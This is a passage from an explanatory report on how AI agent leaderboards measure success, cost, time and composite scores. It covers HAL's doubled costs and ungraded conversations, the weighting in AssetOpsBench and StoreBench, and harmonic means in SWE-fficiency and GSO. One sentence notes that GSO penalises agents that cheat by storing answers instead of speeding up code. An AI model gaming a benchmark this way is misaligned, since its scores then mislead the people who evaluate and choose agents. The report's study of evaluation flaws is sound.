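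A buyer could run a small trial instead of relying on the published frontier. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated one on HAL's records. They gave every agent the same small budget, dropped the half with the lowest success rates, and repeated the process with the rest. On the SWE-bench tasks, this met their target for a good choice for $354, compared with $5,400 for running all 34 agents on every task. The target was lenient, requiring only that in 80% of cases the trial pick an affordable agent that the data couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. The simulation also assumed that the buyer knew the cost of each run beforehand.

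### Costs that HAL counted twice

Separate columns for success and cost can still contain errors. In 2026, Yangze Liu, whose audit also covered the re-grading of τ²-bench, recalculated parts of HAL from its public records and found three errors.

One error affected the cost column. Some of HAL's calls to a model go through a general-purpose library, which passes them on to the provider's own software. The logging tool records the library's call and, nested inside it, the provider's call. Both records contain the same response and token count, and HAL added the two counts together. As a result, the reported cost was exactly double the correct figure in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked. It was correct in 46 runs.

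HAL doubled some costs but not others, which can change which agents are on the frontier. Doubling every cost would have left the same agents there. In the airline table, o4-mini dominates o3 because it solved 56% for $11.36, while o3 solved 54% for $14.56. If HAL had doubled o3's cost but not o4-mini's, o3 would really have cost $7.28 and would belong on the frontier. Liu's example from that table is Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort, which HAL lists at $149.98 but which really cost $74.99. Even at the corrected cost, it isn't on the frontier, because o4-mini is still cheaper and more successful.

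The same holds on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, where o3 with tools and o4-mini without them both solved 9.2% of the tasks, at listed costs of $111.11 and $1.74. Liu found doubled costs in most of the SciCode runs that used an agent scaffold, but in none of those without one. The o3 run may therefore have cost about 32 times as much as the o4-mini run, instead of 64 times, which still makes o4-mini the obvious choice.

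Srinivasan and Menzies found further problems with HAL's costs. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which matters for agents because they send the whole conversation again at each step. In two runs with Anthropic models, HAL seems to have counted this text twice. HAL lists one run at $489.29, 11.7 times their estimate of $41.76. For 16 runs with o3, HAL used prices from before OpenAI cut them by 80%. Readers can enter their own price per token on HAL's pages, which corrects for outdated prices but not for wrong token counts.

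The two audits are hard to reconcile. Across 333 runs, the median ratio of HAL's costs to those of Srinivasan and Menzies was 1.00, which is surprising if HAL doubled about half of its costs. Liu checked fewer runs, which may explain part of the difference. Srinivasan and Menzies may also have included some of the duplicate records in their own estimates, which would make their dollar figures too high as well.

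### Conversations that HAL never graded

The most serious of the three errors affected the success column. HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, and the Generalist is HAL's all-purpose agent. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, which suggests that a general agent sacrifices a lot of performance for flexibility.

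τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends. This happens if the agent transfers the customer to a human employee or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often finishes its work, sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never runs, and HAL records a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but on only 51% of the Generalist's.

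Liu graded the missing conversations by replaying the agent's recorded actions and applying τ-bench's own rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which tied it with Tool-Calling instead of leaving it 13 points behind. But with o3, the Generalist rose from 0.20 to 0.38 and still trailed Tool-Calling, which scored 0.49.

Most of the improvement came from tasks where the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. An agent could pass those by doing nothing, though this is also true for Tool-Calling. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Those gains were real solutions, since the agent had made the required change in all 23 conversations that now passed. The new grades therefore remove the evidence that general agents do much worse on these tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the Generalist is good at customer service.

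The remaining error was in HAL's archive of what the agents did. To work out the correct final state, τ-bench's grader carries out the correct actions in the same simulated system that the agent used. The system adds these to its list of actions, and HAL saved that list as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed a complete correct solution. The error didn't change any scores, but it would mislead researchers who study the records or train models on them.

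Liu reported the errors on September 3, 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three and added warnings, dated October 5, to the leaderboard that the cost error differs between rows and that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, which readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. As of November 3, the scores and archived records were unchanged, and the maintainers had not yet recalculated the costs.

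That response was quick and open, but someone who sorts the table or copies a number from it can still miss the warning. Liu suggests showing the share of graded runs next to each score. A reader who saw "30% success, 51% graded" would have known immediately that something was wrong.

### Why time is harder to compare

An agent's running time depends on how the provider runs the model, as well as on how busy the provider is. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming the hardware and serving software along with any timings, because speed can vary dramatically between setups. It also recommends reporting how long the slowest runs take, for example the time within which 95% of runs finish.

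Averages can exclude slow runs. When Kapoor and colleagues repeated their HumanEval test with older models, LATS was still running on one problem after five hours. They counted the problem as a failure but left its time and cost out of the results, so LATS appears faster and cheaper than it was.

Careful measurement can remove some of the noise. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They gave every agent the same kind of virtual machine and measured the time from when it received its instructions until it finished or reached a limit, excluding setup and grading. Over five repetitions on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra with low reasoning effort took an average of 89.5 seconds per task, varying by only about two seconds. But the benchmark can't control a commercial provider's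 servers, so the same agent could be slower on another day.

Even with a reliable clock, speed depends on more than the model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort, compared with 268 seconds at medium effort. It wrote less text at low effort but needed 56 steps instead of 33, because it kept repeating actions that didn't work. A faster connection to the desktop can also slow an agent down. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from 2 or 3 seconds to a few hundredths of a second or less, GPT-6 Astra sometimes received a screenshot taken before a window had opened, so it had to wait and take another.

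Ranking agents by time can also give different results from ranking them by cost. On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's best score of 91.6% in almost the same time, for $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, all the agents on the frontier for time used GPT-6 Astra, while the frontier for cost included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. A leaderboard that used cost to represent speed would hide these differences. The Open Agent Leaderboard's data description lists cost and the number of steps but no time, so buyers who need a fast agent have to measure time separately.

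Time limits also affect success. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, sets a limit for each task, usually five minutes. In September 2025, the makers of the agent OB-1 submitted a score that would have put it first, but they had allowed 30 minutes for every task. This raised the limit on 75 tasks, left it unchanged on two and lowered it on three. Terminal-Bench's maintainers compared this to giving one student extra time in an exam. They assumed an honest mistake, replaced the score with a footnote, and added a check of time limits to their approval process. OB-1 still came first when rerun under the correct limits, which showed that the extra time had not decided the ranking.

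### Cost per success

Cost per success combines the two columns without an explicit λ. It is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, or c/p. Among the Open Agent Leaderboard's top five, it ranges from $1.06 for the Gemini agent to $11.99 for Claude Code.

If every attempt at every task has the same chance of success, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to complete a task, so c/p is the expected cost of trying until it succeeds. But c/p would be misleading for agent X in the previous section, which always solves the same half of the tasks and would never solve the other half, however much was spent on retries.

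Cost per success also doesn't account for how much a success is worth. It ranks the Claude Opus version of ReAct + Shortlisting, at $6.10, ahead of OpenAI Solo, at $11.70. But a company that pays an engineer $200 to finish each failed task would save money with OpenAI Solo, because its higher success rate would save far more in engineer pay than the agent adds in cost.

The measure especially favors agents that give up early. In an invented example, agents P and Q each attempt 100 tasks, 20 of them easy. Both solve all the easy tasks at $0.50 each. P spends $2.50 on each of the 80 hard tasks and solves 40 of them. Q spends $0.05 on each hard task before giving up.

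| Agent | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | $210 | $2.10 | $3.50 |
| Q | 20 | $14 | $0.14 | $0.70 |

Q is no cheaper than P on the tasks that both solve, even though its average cost is one-fifteenth of P's per attempt and one-fifth per success. The extra cost per extra success is the useful figure for choosing between them. P solves 40 more tasks for $196 more, or $4.90 each. If a person charges $10 to finish each unsolved task, the total bill is $610 with P and $814 with Q.

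An agent that crashes at the start of a task looks cheap for the same reason. The Open Agent Leaderboard's data include the percentage of runs that finished, which helps readers spot such agents. But giving up early can be useful if the agent recognises that it won't solve the task and says so, because this saves money and lets a person take over sooner.

In the available data, failed runs usually cost more than successful ones. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, they cost 20% to 54% more. In HAL's SWE-bench runs, Srinivasan and Menzies found that an attempt cost $4.38 on average for tasks that agents rarely solved and $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. The medium tasks are the best at separating good agents from bad ones, but a buyer who tests agents only on those tasks would underestimate the cost of the full set by about 20%. Srinivasan and Menzies recommend estimating costs from a separate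 random sample of tasks.

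## AssetOpsBench and StoreBench: how far the weights decide the order

Some leaderboards list success and cost in separate columns, and readers decide how much each matters. Other benchmarks publish a weight for each component and rank agents by the weighted sum, so anyone can test how much the order depends on the weights. In the AssetOpsBench challenge, an industrial maintenance competition, a small change to one weight would have produced a different winner. In StoreBench, where agents run an online clothes shop, almost no change to the weights affects the order.

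### A competition in industrial maintenance

AssetOpsBench tests agents on looking after equipment such as chillers, which cool large buildings. An agent might have to retrieve a machine's work orders for 2017, list the faults its temperature sensors can detect, or suggest which repairs to combine into one visit.

The challenge ran in autumn 2025 as part of CODS, a data science conference in India. Of the 149 teams that registered, 11 made the final ranking, which required a valid score on both tracks. Teams could change only how the system divides a request into steps in the planning track, and only how it carries out a given plan in the execution track. Every entry used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the scores compare the teams' prompts and code.

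Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, describe the scoring. Each team had a public score on 11 scenarios, a hidden score on 11 new ones, and a semantic matching score called t-match:

track score = 0.6·public + 0.3·hidden + 0.1·t-match

final score = 0.4·planning + 0.6·execution

The organisers gave execution more weight because they considered it harder and more relevant to real use. The top four teams finished as follows:

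| Place | Team | Planning | Execution | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smart Maintenance Crew | 56.528 | 57.318 | 57.002 |
| 2 | WaterLevel | 60.049 | 54.593 | 56.775 |
| 3 | LostSouls | 51.857 | 51.869 | 51.864 |
| 4 | BlueCube | 60.049 | 46.406 | 51.863 |

### A 10% weight that counted for almost nothing

The public and hidden scores run from 0 to 100, but t-match runs from 0 to 1, and the organisers added them without rescaling. So t-match contributed at most 0.05 points to any track score, despite its stated weight of 10%.

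Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking with t-match multiplied by 100, which puts it on the same scale as the other scores so that it really counts for 10%. WaterLevel then wins by 0.126 points, and third and fourth place also swap. Smart Maintenance Crew won the official ranking by 0.227 points only because a scaling error left t-match with almost no effect. Dropping t-match altogether would have widened that lead to just 0.230 points.

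The weights on the two tracks also affect the ranking. Smart Maintenance Crew leads WaterLevel by 2.725 points on execution and trails by 3.521 on planning, so the two tie when execution has a weight of about 0.56. With equal weights, WaterLevel wins by 0.398 points. LostSouls and BlueCube tie at an execution weight of 0.5999, so BlueCube would have taken third place if the organisers had lowered that weight from 0.6 by about 0.0001.

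Patel and colleagues also tried 80 combinations of track weights and t-match scales, and Smart Maintenance Crew came first in only 44% of them. Their conclusion that most plausible alternatives produce a different winner seems too strong, because their execution weights range from 0 to 1 and so include rankings that ignore execution. If the t-match scale is left unchanged, Smart Maintenance Crew stays first at any execution weight from 0.564 to 0.9998, so anyone who thinks execution should count for 60% or 80% would pick the same winner. Correcting the t-match scale could change the winner.

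### Public scores and hidden scores

The public score was too coarse to separate the leading teams. Each of the 11 scenarios earned either about 9.09 points or nothing. In planning, 20 teams had eight different positive scores, and four tied at the top with 72.73. In execution, 13 teams had five different scores. The hidden planning scenarios had the least weight, yet each was worth 1.09 points in the final score, nearly five times the winning margin.

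In planning, teams with high public scores also tended to have high hidden ones (the rank correlation across 20 teams was 0.69, or 0.62 in an appendix), although scores fell by 11.3 points on average from public to hidden. In execution, the correlation was −0.13, and Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores carried no information about hidden ones. With only 13 teams, however, the data would also fit a true correlation of up to about 0.45, so public execution scores may still be of some use, though these results give no reason to trust them.

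The formula nevertheless gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden one. Smart Maintenance Crew, the winner, solved eight of the 11 public execution scenarios but only five of the hidden ones. BlueCube, in fourth place, solved five public and seven hidden ones, and it also solved six hidden planning scenarios to the winner's five. On hidden results alone, BlueCube would have beaten the winner whatever the weights on the two tracks. It would also have beaten the winner under the official formula if the hidden score had carried a little over half of the two scores' combined weight, instead of a third.

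Teams had up to 50 attempts, saw their public score after each one, and entered the final ranking with their best attempt. A high public score may therefore partly reflect tuning to those 11 scenarios. The hidden score is a better guide to performance on new tasks, though a lead of one or two scenarios out of 11 could easily be luck.

### Running a shop

In October 2026, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, tested seven models as managers of a fictional online clothes shop. The agent sets prices, orders stock, ships parcels and refunds returns on real e-commerce software while suppliers fail and demand shifts, sometimes without warning. Each model played 11 scenarios of 30 to 45 simulated days, nine times each. The score is

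0.7·business + 0.2·reliability + 0.1·continuity

The Business score measures how much the shop's net assets grow. An agent scores 0 if it does as well as a simple program that attends but never acts, and 1 if it does as well as the best of several scripted programs. Because these reference points are fixed, adding a very bad agent can't change the order of the others the way it did on the invented board of A, B and Z. Reliability is the average of the share of orders shipped on time and the share of returns handled properly. Continuity is the share of the shop's 12-hour periods that the agent attended, so an agent that quits early loses points.

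| Agent | Score | Business | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.614 | 0.852 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.573 | 0.834 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 0.520 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.465 | 0.805 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.440 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.398 | 0.799 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.644 |
| Human experts | 0.708 | 0.599 | 0.944 |

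Every agent in the table scored 1.000 on continuity, which adds 0.1 to each total and doesn't affect the order. Each of the top four models beats every model below it on both of the other components, so their ranks would change only if a weight were negative. The same is true of Muse Spark 1.2, which is last on both.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried two other sets of weights and called the ranking essentially stable. The components support a stronger statement, because 20 of the 21 pairs of models keep their order under any weights. The exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini leads by 0.042 on business, and GPT leads by 0.080 on reliability. If continuity keeps its weight of 0.1 and reliability has a weight of r, business has 0.9 − r, and the two models tie when

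(0.9 − r) × 0.042 = r × 0.080

This gives r ≈ 0.31. Gemini ranks higher at the official weight of 0.2, and GPT would rank higher at any weight above 0.31.

### When a change of weights can reverse a pair

The same reasoning applies to any score that is a weighted sum. No choice of weights can rank an agent below one it dominates, so changing the weights can reverse the order of two agents only if each leads on some component.

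Suppose that one agent leads by a on the first component, the other leads by b on the second, and they are equal on everything else. If the two components share a total weight of T, the agents tie when the first component has a weight of

w = T·b / (a + b)

Above this switching weight, the agent that leads on the first component ranks higher. The formula gives these results for the closest pairs in the two benchmarks:

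| Component | Official weight | Switching weight | Ahead above it | Ahead below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.6 | 0.56 | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel |
| Execution | 0.6 | 0.5999 | LostSouls | BlueCube |
| Reliability | 0.2 | 0.31 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Reliability | 0.2 | 0.13 | Human experts | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

If agents differ on three or more components, the switching weight also depends on how the remaining weights change to make room.

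A possible reversal in the ranking matters only if someone might reasonably choose the weights that cause it. In the AssetOpsBench challenge, the ninth-placed team, horizon, had the highest execution score, 0.005 points above the winner's, but trailed the winner by almost 24 points on planning. It would come first only if execution had more than 99.98% of the weight.

Adding a component to a score can increase the number of model pairs whose order depends on the weights, but never reduce it. StoreBench leaves cost out of its score. A run costs about $1 with Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol, $7.50 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $31 with Claude Fable 5. If the score included cost, the two cheaper models would have a component on which they beat both Claude models, and a large enough weight on it would put them ahead overall.

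### People against the best model

Raghuvanshi and colleagues hired 11 people with e-commerce experience to run the same shop with the same tools. The experts scored 0.708, just above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.700. They shipped and refunded more reliably than the model but made slightly less money, so they score higher only if reliability has a weight above about 0.13.

An owner who cares only about profit could argue for a weight below that. The shop pays fines for late orders and ignored returns, which already lower the business score, so the reliability component counts some of the same failures again. But a real shop could also lose customers over poor service after the period the simulation covers.

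The experts' lead also depends on which of their attempts count. Raghuvanshi and colleagues kept one result for each scenario and version of the simulated world. In three of the 33 cases, they replaced an earlier completed attempt, twice after coaching the participant and once after a technical fault. Using the earliest completed attempts would lower the experts' average to 0.656, below the averages of DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8. The choice of attempts is therefore a stronger reason than the weights to doubt that the experts came first.

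### Choices outside the formula

Choices other than the weights can change a model's rank, even when no reweighting would. Muse Spark 1.2 is last on every component that separates the models, but it came fifth when the agents ran the shop for a full simulated year, scoring 0.862 against 0.783 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.496 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The year-long test also used different agent software, Claude Code, so it is unclear whether the longer period or the software raised its rank.

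The mix of scenarios also sets the weights. StoreBench counts its 11 short scenarios equally, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats Claude Opus 4.8 in seven of them. In the other four, which involve a failed supplier, a sudden fall in demand, a trade war and a combination of troubles, Claude averages 0.69 and DeepSeek 0.63. Picking those four after seeing the results exaggerates Claude's advantage, but a shop expecting a turbulent year might still want to compare the models on them separately.

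Scoring each run as a pass or fail changes the order again. A run passes if its score reaches a threshold set for that scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol passes 19% of its runs and Gemini 15%, although Gemini has the higher average score. The experts pass only 39%, compared with DeepSeek's 49%, because their results vary more.

### Partial credit and complete solutions

*UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 77 tasks in the game engine Unity, such as animating a door or building a vehicle that steers and brakes realistically. 1,178 tests check separate parts of the work, and the official score is the average share of tests passed per task. The paper ranks 32 combinations of model and agent software under five scoring rules: the official one, three others that give partial credit, and one that counts only tasks where every test passes.

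The four partial-credit rules produced nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations of 0.978 to 0.998 between them, and each kept at least four of the official top five. The all-or-nothing rule had a correlation of 0.828 with the official ranking and kept three of the top five. Zhou and colleagues expected this difference because the all-or-nothing rule counts only complete solutions. A developer who plans to finish the work by hand may prefer the agent that gets furthest on average, while someone who wants to use the result as it is needs complete solutions.

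The choice of tasks seems to affect which entry comes first more than the choice between partial-credit rules does. Zhou and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from the 77 tasks, allowing repeats and keeping the number in each category constant. The official leader, GPT 5.6 Sol with the agent software Codex, came first in only 32% of the samples. One of the official top three came first in 80%. Each combination of model and agent software attempted every task only once, so the true uncertainty is larger.

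### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Benchmark developers often test their weights by changing them and calculating the rank correlation between the old and new rankings. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, gives its three layers of tasks weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With equal weights, the correlation is 0.976. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, reports correlations of at least 0.98 for 11 other ways of combining its components.

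A high rank correlation can still hide a change of winner. Giving planning and execution equal weight in the AssetOpsBench challenge swaps first and second place, third and fourth, and seventh and eighth. The rank correlation with the official order is still 0.97, because no team moves more than one place. For a competition with prizes, the swap at the top matters far more than the correlation. *SQBench* and *DMAIC-Bench* do better by also reporting that the leader stayed first in every version they tested.

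### The case for composites

Publishing only the separate columns, as *AutomationBench* does with score and cost, avoids weights that can easily change the winner. But someone who needs one agent still has to weigh the columns against each other. On UnityBench-Mini3D, GPT 5.6 Sol with Codex scores 72.5% at $24.88 per task, and Grok 4.5 with Grok Build scores 71.2% at $7.99. Choosing the first means paying about $13 more per task for each extra percentage point, whether or not the buyer works that out. Publishing a weight makes the trade-off explicit, so other people can disagree with it.

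Huang classifies a score that trades success against cost or time as a claim about utility, meaning which agent is best under a stated rule, not which is most capable. Read that way, a composite is a reasonable recommendation for people who accept the rule. Competition organizers also need a rule for choosing a winner, and developers who train a model by trial and error usually need a single number to use as the reward.

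Some weights also have a basis beyond the developers' preferences. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), one office benchmark weights tasks by how long people take to do them or by an estimate of their price. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) fixes a 70:30 split between effectiveness and efficiency, then learns the weights of individual measures from human preferences. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) gives less weight to measures that depend mostly on a language model's judgement. This lower weight reflects how far the developers trust the measurements, not what users value.

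A composite can also avoid rewarding agents that are efficient but ineffective. *Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games* (2026) describes a competition for small game-playing agents, which are not language models. The organisers calculated an efficiency score from speed, memory, energy and size, with a weight of 0.4 on speed. They then multiplied this score by the ratio of the agent's win rate to a target, with the ratio capped at 1. An agent that reached a tenth of the target therefore kept only a tenth of its efficiency score.

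Publishing the weights isn't enough. *Work Agents* asks developers to state where the weights come from, what they apply to and how the scores are normalised. The weights in the AssetOpsBench formula were clear but misleading, because t-match wasn't scaled. Outsiders can recalculate the track weights only because Patel and colleagues published each team's planning and execution scores.

The organisers should also choose the weights before they see the results. In the AssetOpsBench challenge, anyone who knew the track scores could have picked the winner by setting the execution weight at 0.55 or 0.6, and either would have looked reasonable. Nothing suggests that the organisers did this. Reporting that the top two teams swap places at a weight of 0.56, next to the official 0.6, would have shown readers how little separated them.

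## SWE-fficiency, GSO and ALE-Bench: how the averaging rule decides the order

The composites in the previous section combine several measures. Some benchmarks use only one, such as how much faster an agent makes a program, but their developers still have to average it over the tasks. When each task is a pass or a fail, the average is the share of passes. But speedups range from a few percent to many thousandfold, so different kinds of average can rank the same agents differently.

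### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

Suppose computer X takes 10 seconds on one task and 100 on another, while computer Y takes 100 and 10. Dividing Y's times by X's gives 10 and 0.1. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 5.05, so Y seems to take about five times as long as X. But dividing X's times by Y's gives 0.1 and 10, which have the same mean, so X also seems to take about five times as long as Y.

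Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned against averaging ratios this way and recommended the geometric mean. For n values, the three common means are

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

The geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 is 1, so X and Y come out equal whichever of them serves as the reference.

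Two years later, Smith (1988) replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't reflect how long the work takes. In Smith's example, one computer runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, a second runs them in 10 and 100, and a third takes 20 seconds for each. Their total times are 1,001, 110 and 40 seconds, but the first two have equal geometric means. The arithmetic mean of the speeds puts the first computer, the slowest overall, about ten times ahead of the other two. Only the harmonic mean of the speeds agrees with the total times, because for programs of equal size it equals the total work divided by the total time.

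The choice of mean can matter even more when one result is very low. In this invented example, two agents attempt ten tasks, and a score of 1 means matching an expert's speed:

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 on nine tasks, 0.001 on the tenth | 0.90 | 0.501 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 on all ten tasks | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The first agent wins easily on the arithmetic mean, ties on the geometric mean and loses badly on the harmonic mean. If the ten tasks are steps in one job, and each takes a minute at the expert's speed, the harmonic mean gives the sensible answer, because the job takes 1,009 minutes with the first agent's code and 20 with the second's. If the tasks belong to ten different customers, many people would prefer the first agent, because its code runs twice as fast as the second's for nine of them.

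### Two benchmarks for faster code

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including NumPy and pandas. The agent receives a library's code and a slow workload, which it must speed up without breaking the library's tests. A human expert has already sped up the same code. The score for a task is the speedup ratio, the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert makes the workload 5 times as fast and the agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as no change, which is a speedup of 1.

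The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, with any ratio below 0.001 raised to 0.001. Ma and colleagues chose a ratio instead of a pass rate so that agents could still improve their scores after they outperform the experts.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a similar benchmark of 102 tasks, but each is graded pass or fail. A patch passes if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed. The GSO leaderboard has since added a second score that penalises cheating, such as storing answers instead of computing them faster.

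GSO also uses a harmonic mean, but only within a task. Each task has several speed tests, and Shetty and colleagues wanted to stop a huge gain on one from hiding a slowdown on another. If an agent makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, the geometric mean speedup is 10, but the harmonic mean is 0.2, so the patch fails. A terrible result can make the agent fail only one of GSO's 102 tasks, whereas SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean across tasks, so a single terrible result can lower the whole score.

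### One task with a third of the weight

Each SWE-fficiency task adds 1 divided by its speedup ratio to the denominator of the harmonic mean, and a larger denominator means a lower score. A task where the agent matches the expert adds 1, and one where it doubles the expert's speedup adds 0.5. Beating the expert on a task therefore lowers the denominator by less than 1 compared with matching the expert. A ratio of 0.01 adds 100, and a ratio at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000, about twice as much as matching the expert on all 498 tasks.

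*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) examined eight agents that appear on both leaderboards. Each agent's ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator of its SWE-fficiency score. For the leader, Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 made up 33.6%. If the agent had matched the expert on that task and its other results had stayed the same, its score would have risen from 0.225 to 0.34. Its lead over second-placed GPT-5 corresponds to a difference of about 957 in the denominator, which is less than one task at the floor adds.

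Ma and colleagues introduced the floor to stop near-zero results from dominating the score. Without it, a failed patch on the task with the largest expert speedup, about 249,000-fold, would add about 249,000 to the denominator. The floor reduces the maximum to 1,000, but that is still far too high to stop such results from dominating a benchmark of 498 tasks.

An agent can also get a low ratio without doing any harm. On one pandas task, the expert made the workload 20.5 times as fast, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made it 2.3 times as fast. This useful patch adds 8.9 to the denominator. On another pandas task, the expert's speedup was only 1.38, so a patch that broke the library would add 1.38. Matching the expert would add 1 on either task, so the penalty for falling short of the expert is about 20 times as large for the useful patch as for the broken one.

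The harmonic mean also makes it easy to misread the headline result as describing a typical task. Ma and colleagues report that agents on average achieve less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup. That figure is Claude Opus 4.5's score, but the model's median ratio is 0.986, so on a typical task it practically matches the expert.

### The same eight agents on two leaderboards

The official rankings of GSO and SWE-fficiency disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs that the eight agents form. All eight use the same agent software, OpenHands, with different models. To see how much the largest penalties matter, Chen and colleagues also raised SWE-fficiency's floor from 0.001 to 0.5. A task can then add at most 2 to the denominator, so the worst result costs no more than the best one can save. The data are from April 2026:

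| Model | Rank on GSO | Official rank on SWE-fficiency | Rank with floor at 0.5 | Median ratio | Tasks where it beats the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.919 | 185 |
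| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.993 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.497 | 38 |

The higher floor changes six of the eight ranks. The two benchmarks now have the same top four in the same order, and the number of agent pairs ranked in opposite order falls from 9 to 3. With only eight agents, this could partly be luck, but it suggests that the averaging rule caused much of the original difference between the rankings.

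Chen and colleagues also swapped the scoring rules. When they graded the SWE-fficiency results as passes and fails, as GSO does, 6 disagreements with GSO's ranking remained. When they scored the GSO results with SWE-fficiency's rule, they found 11 disagreements with SWE-fficiency's ranking, more than when each benchmark used its own rule. This increase is easier to explain if the harmonic mean mostly reflects a few tasks than if it measures a general skill, because the tasks that dominate one benchmark don't appear on the other.

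Each agent attempted each SWE-fficiency task only once, and another attempt could produce a different patch on a task that carries a third of the weight. Ma and colleagues argue that the differences between agents reflect real gaps in capability because repeated measurements change the scores by less than 0.5%, but those measurements only time the same patches again. In their November 2026 study, Dong and colleagues sorted agents into tiers, each made up of agents that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the tier's leader. The official SWE-fficiency score put all seven models they tested in one tier, while the pass rate, which uses less detailed data, produced four. The pass rate counts the tasks where a model matched the expert, and in this analysis it left out 68 tasks with small expert speedups.

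The expert's speedup, which every ratio depends on, can also vary between machines. Chen and colleagues ran the experts' patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. 470 of the 498 SWE-fficiency patches and 91 of the 102 GSO patches made the code faster in every run, but only 411 SWE-fficiency patches and 39 GSO patches met the benchmarks' stricter requirements every time. On a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, the median expert patch changed the running time by 0.03%, too little to serve as a reference.

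### When a strict score makes sense

Chen and colleagues think it is reasonable to penalize very slow results heavily. If a company runs all its workloads one after another, a single slow one can delay the rest, which is Smith's argument for the harmonic mean.

SWE-fficiency doesn't quite follow Smith's advice to add up the times before comparing them with a reference. It compares each task with the expert first, so its harmonic mean measures total time in an imaginary job where every workload takes one second with the expert's code. In this job, a workload that the expert made 1,000 times faster takes 1,000 seconds before optimization, even if it really took only one. In real time, the longest workload takes 257 seconds, about 12% of the total for all 498 workloads.

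A total in real seconds would depend on how long each workload script runs, and the benchmark's authors could have made any of the scripts they wrote run longer or shorter. Comparing the result on each task with an expert's avoids that, but gives the most weight to the tasks where the expert found the largest speedup.

The official score therefore suits someone who thinks that missing one thousandfold speedup is much worse than missing many twofold ones, as the maintainer of a widely used library might well think. The median ratio, or the share of tasks where the agent matches the expert, is more useful to someone who wants to know how an agent does on an ordinary task. Raising the floor to 0.5 is also imperfect, because a patch that reaches 40% of the expert's speedup would get the same score as one that reaches 1%. Chen and colleagues don't propose it as a perfect remedy.

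### What a pass leaves out on ALE-Bench

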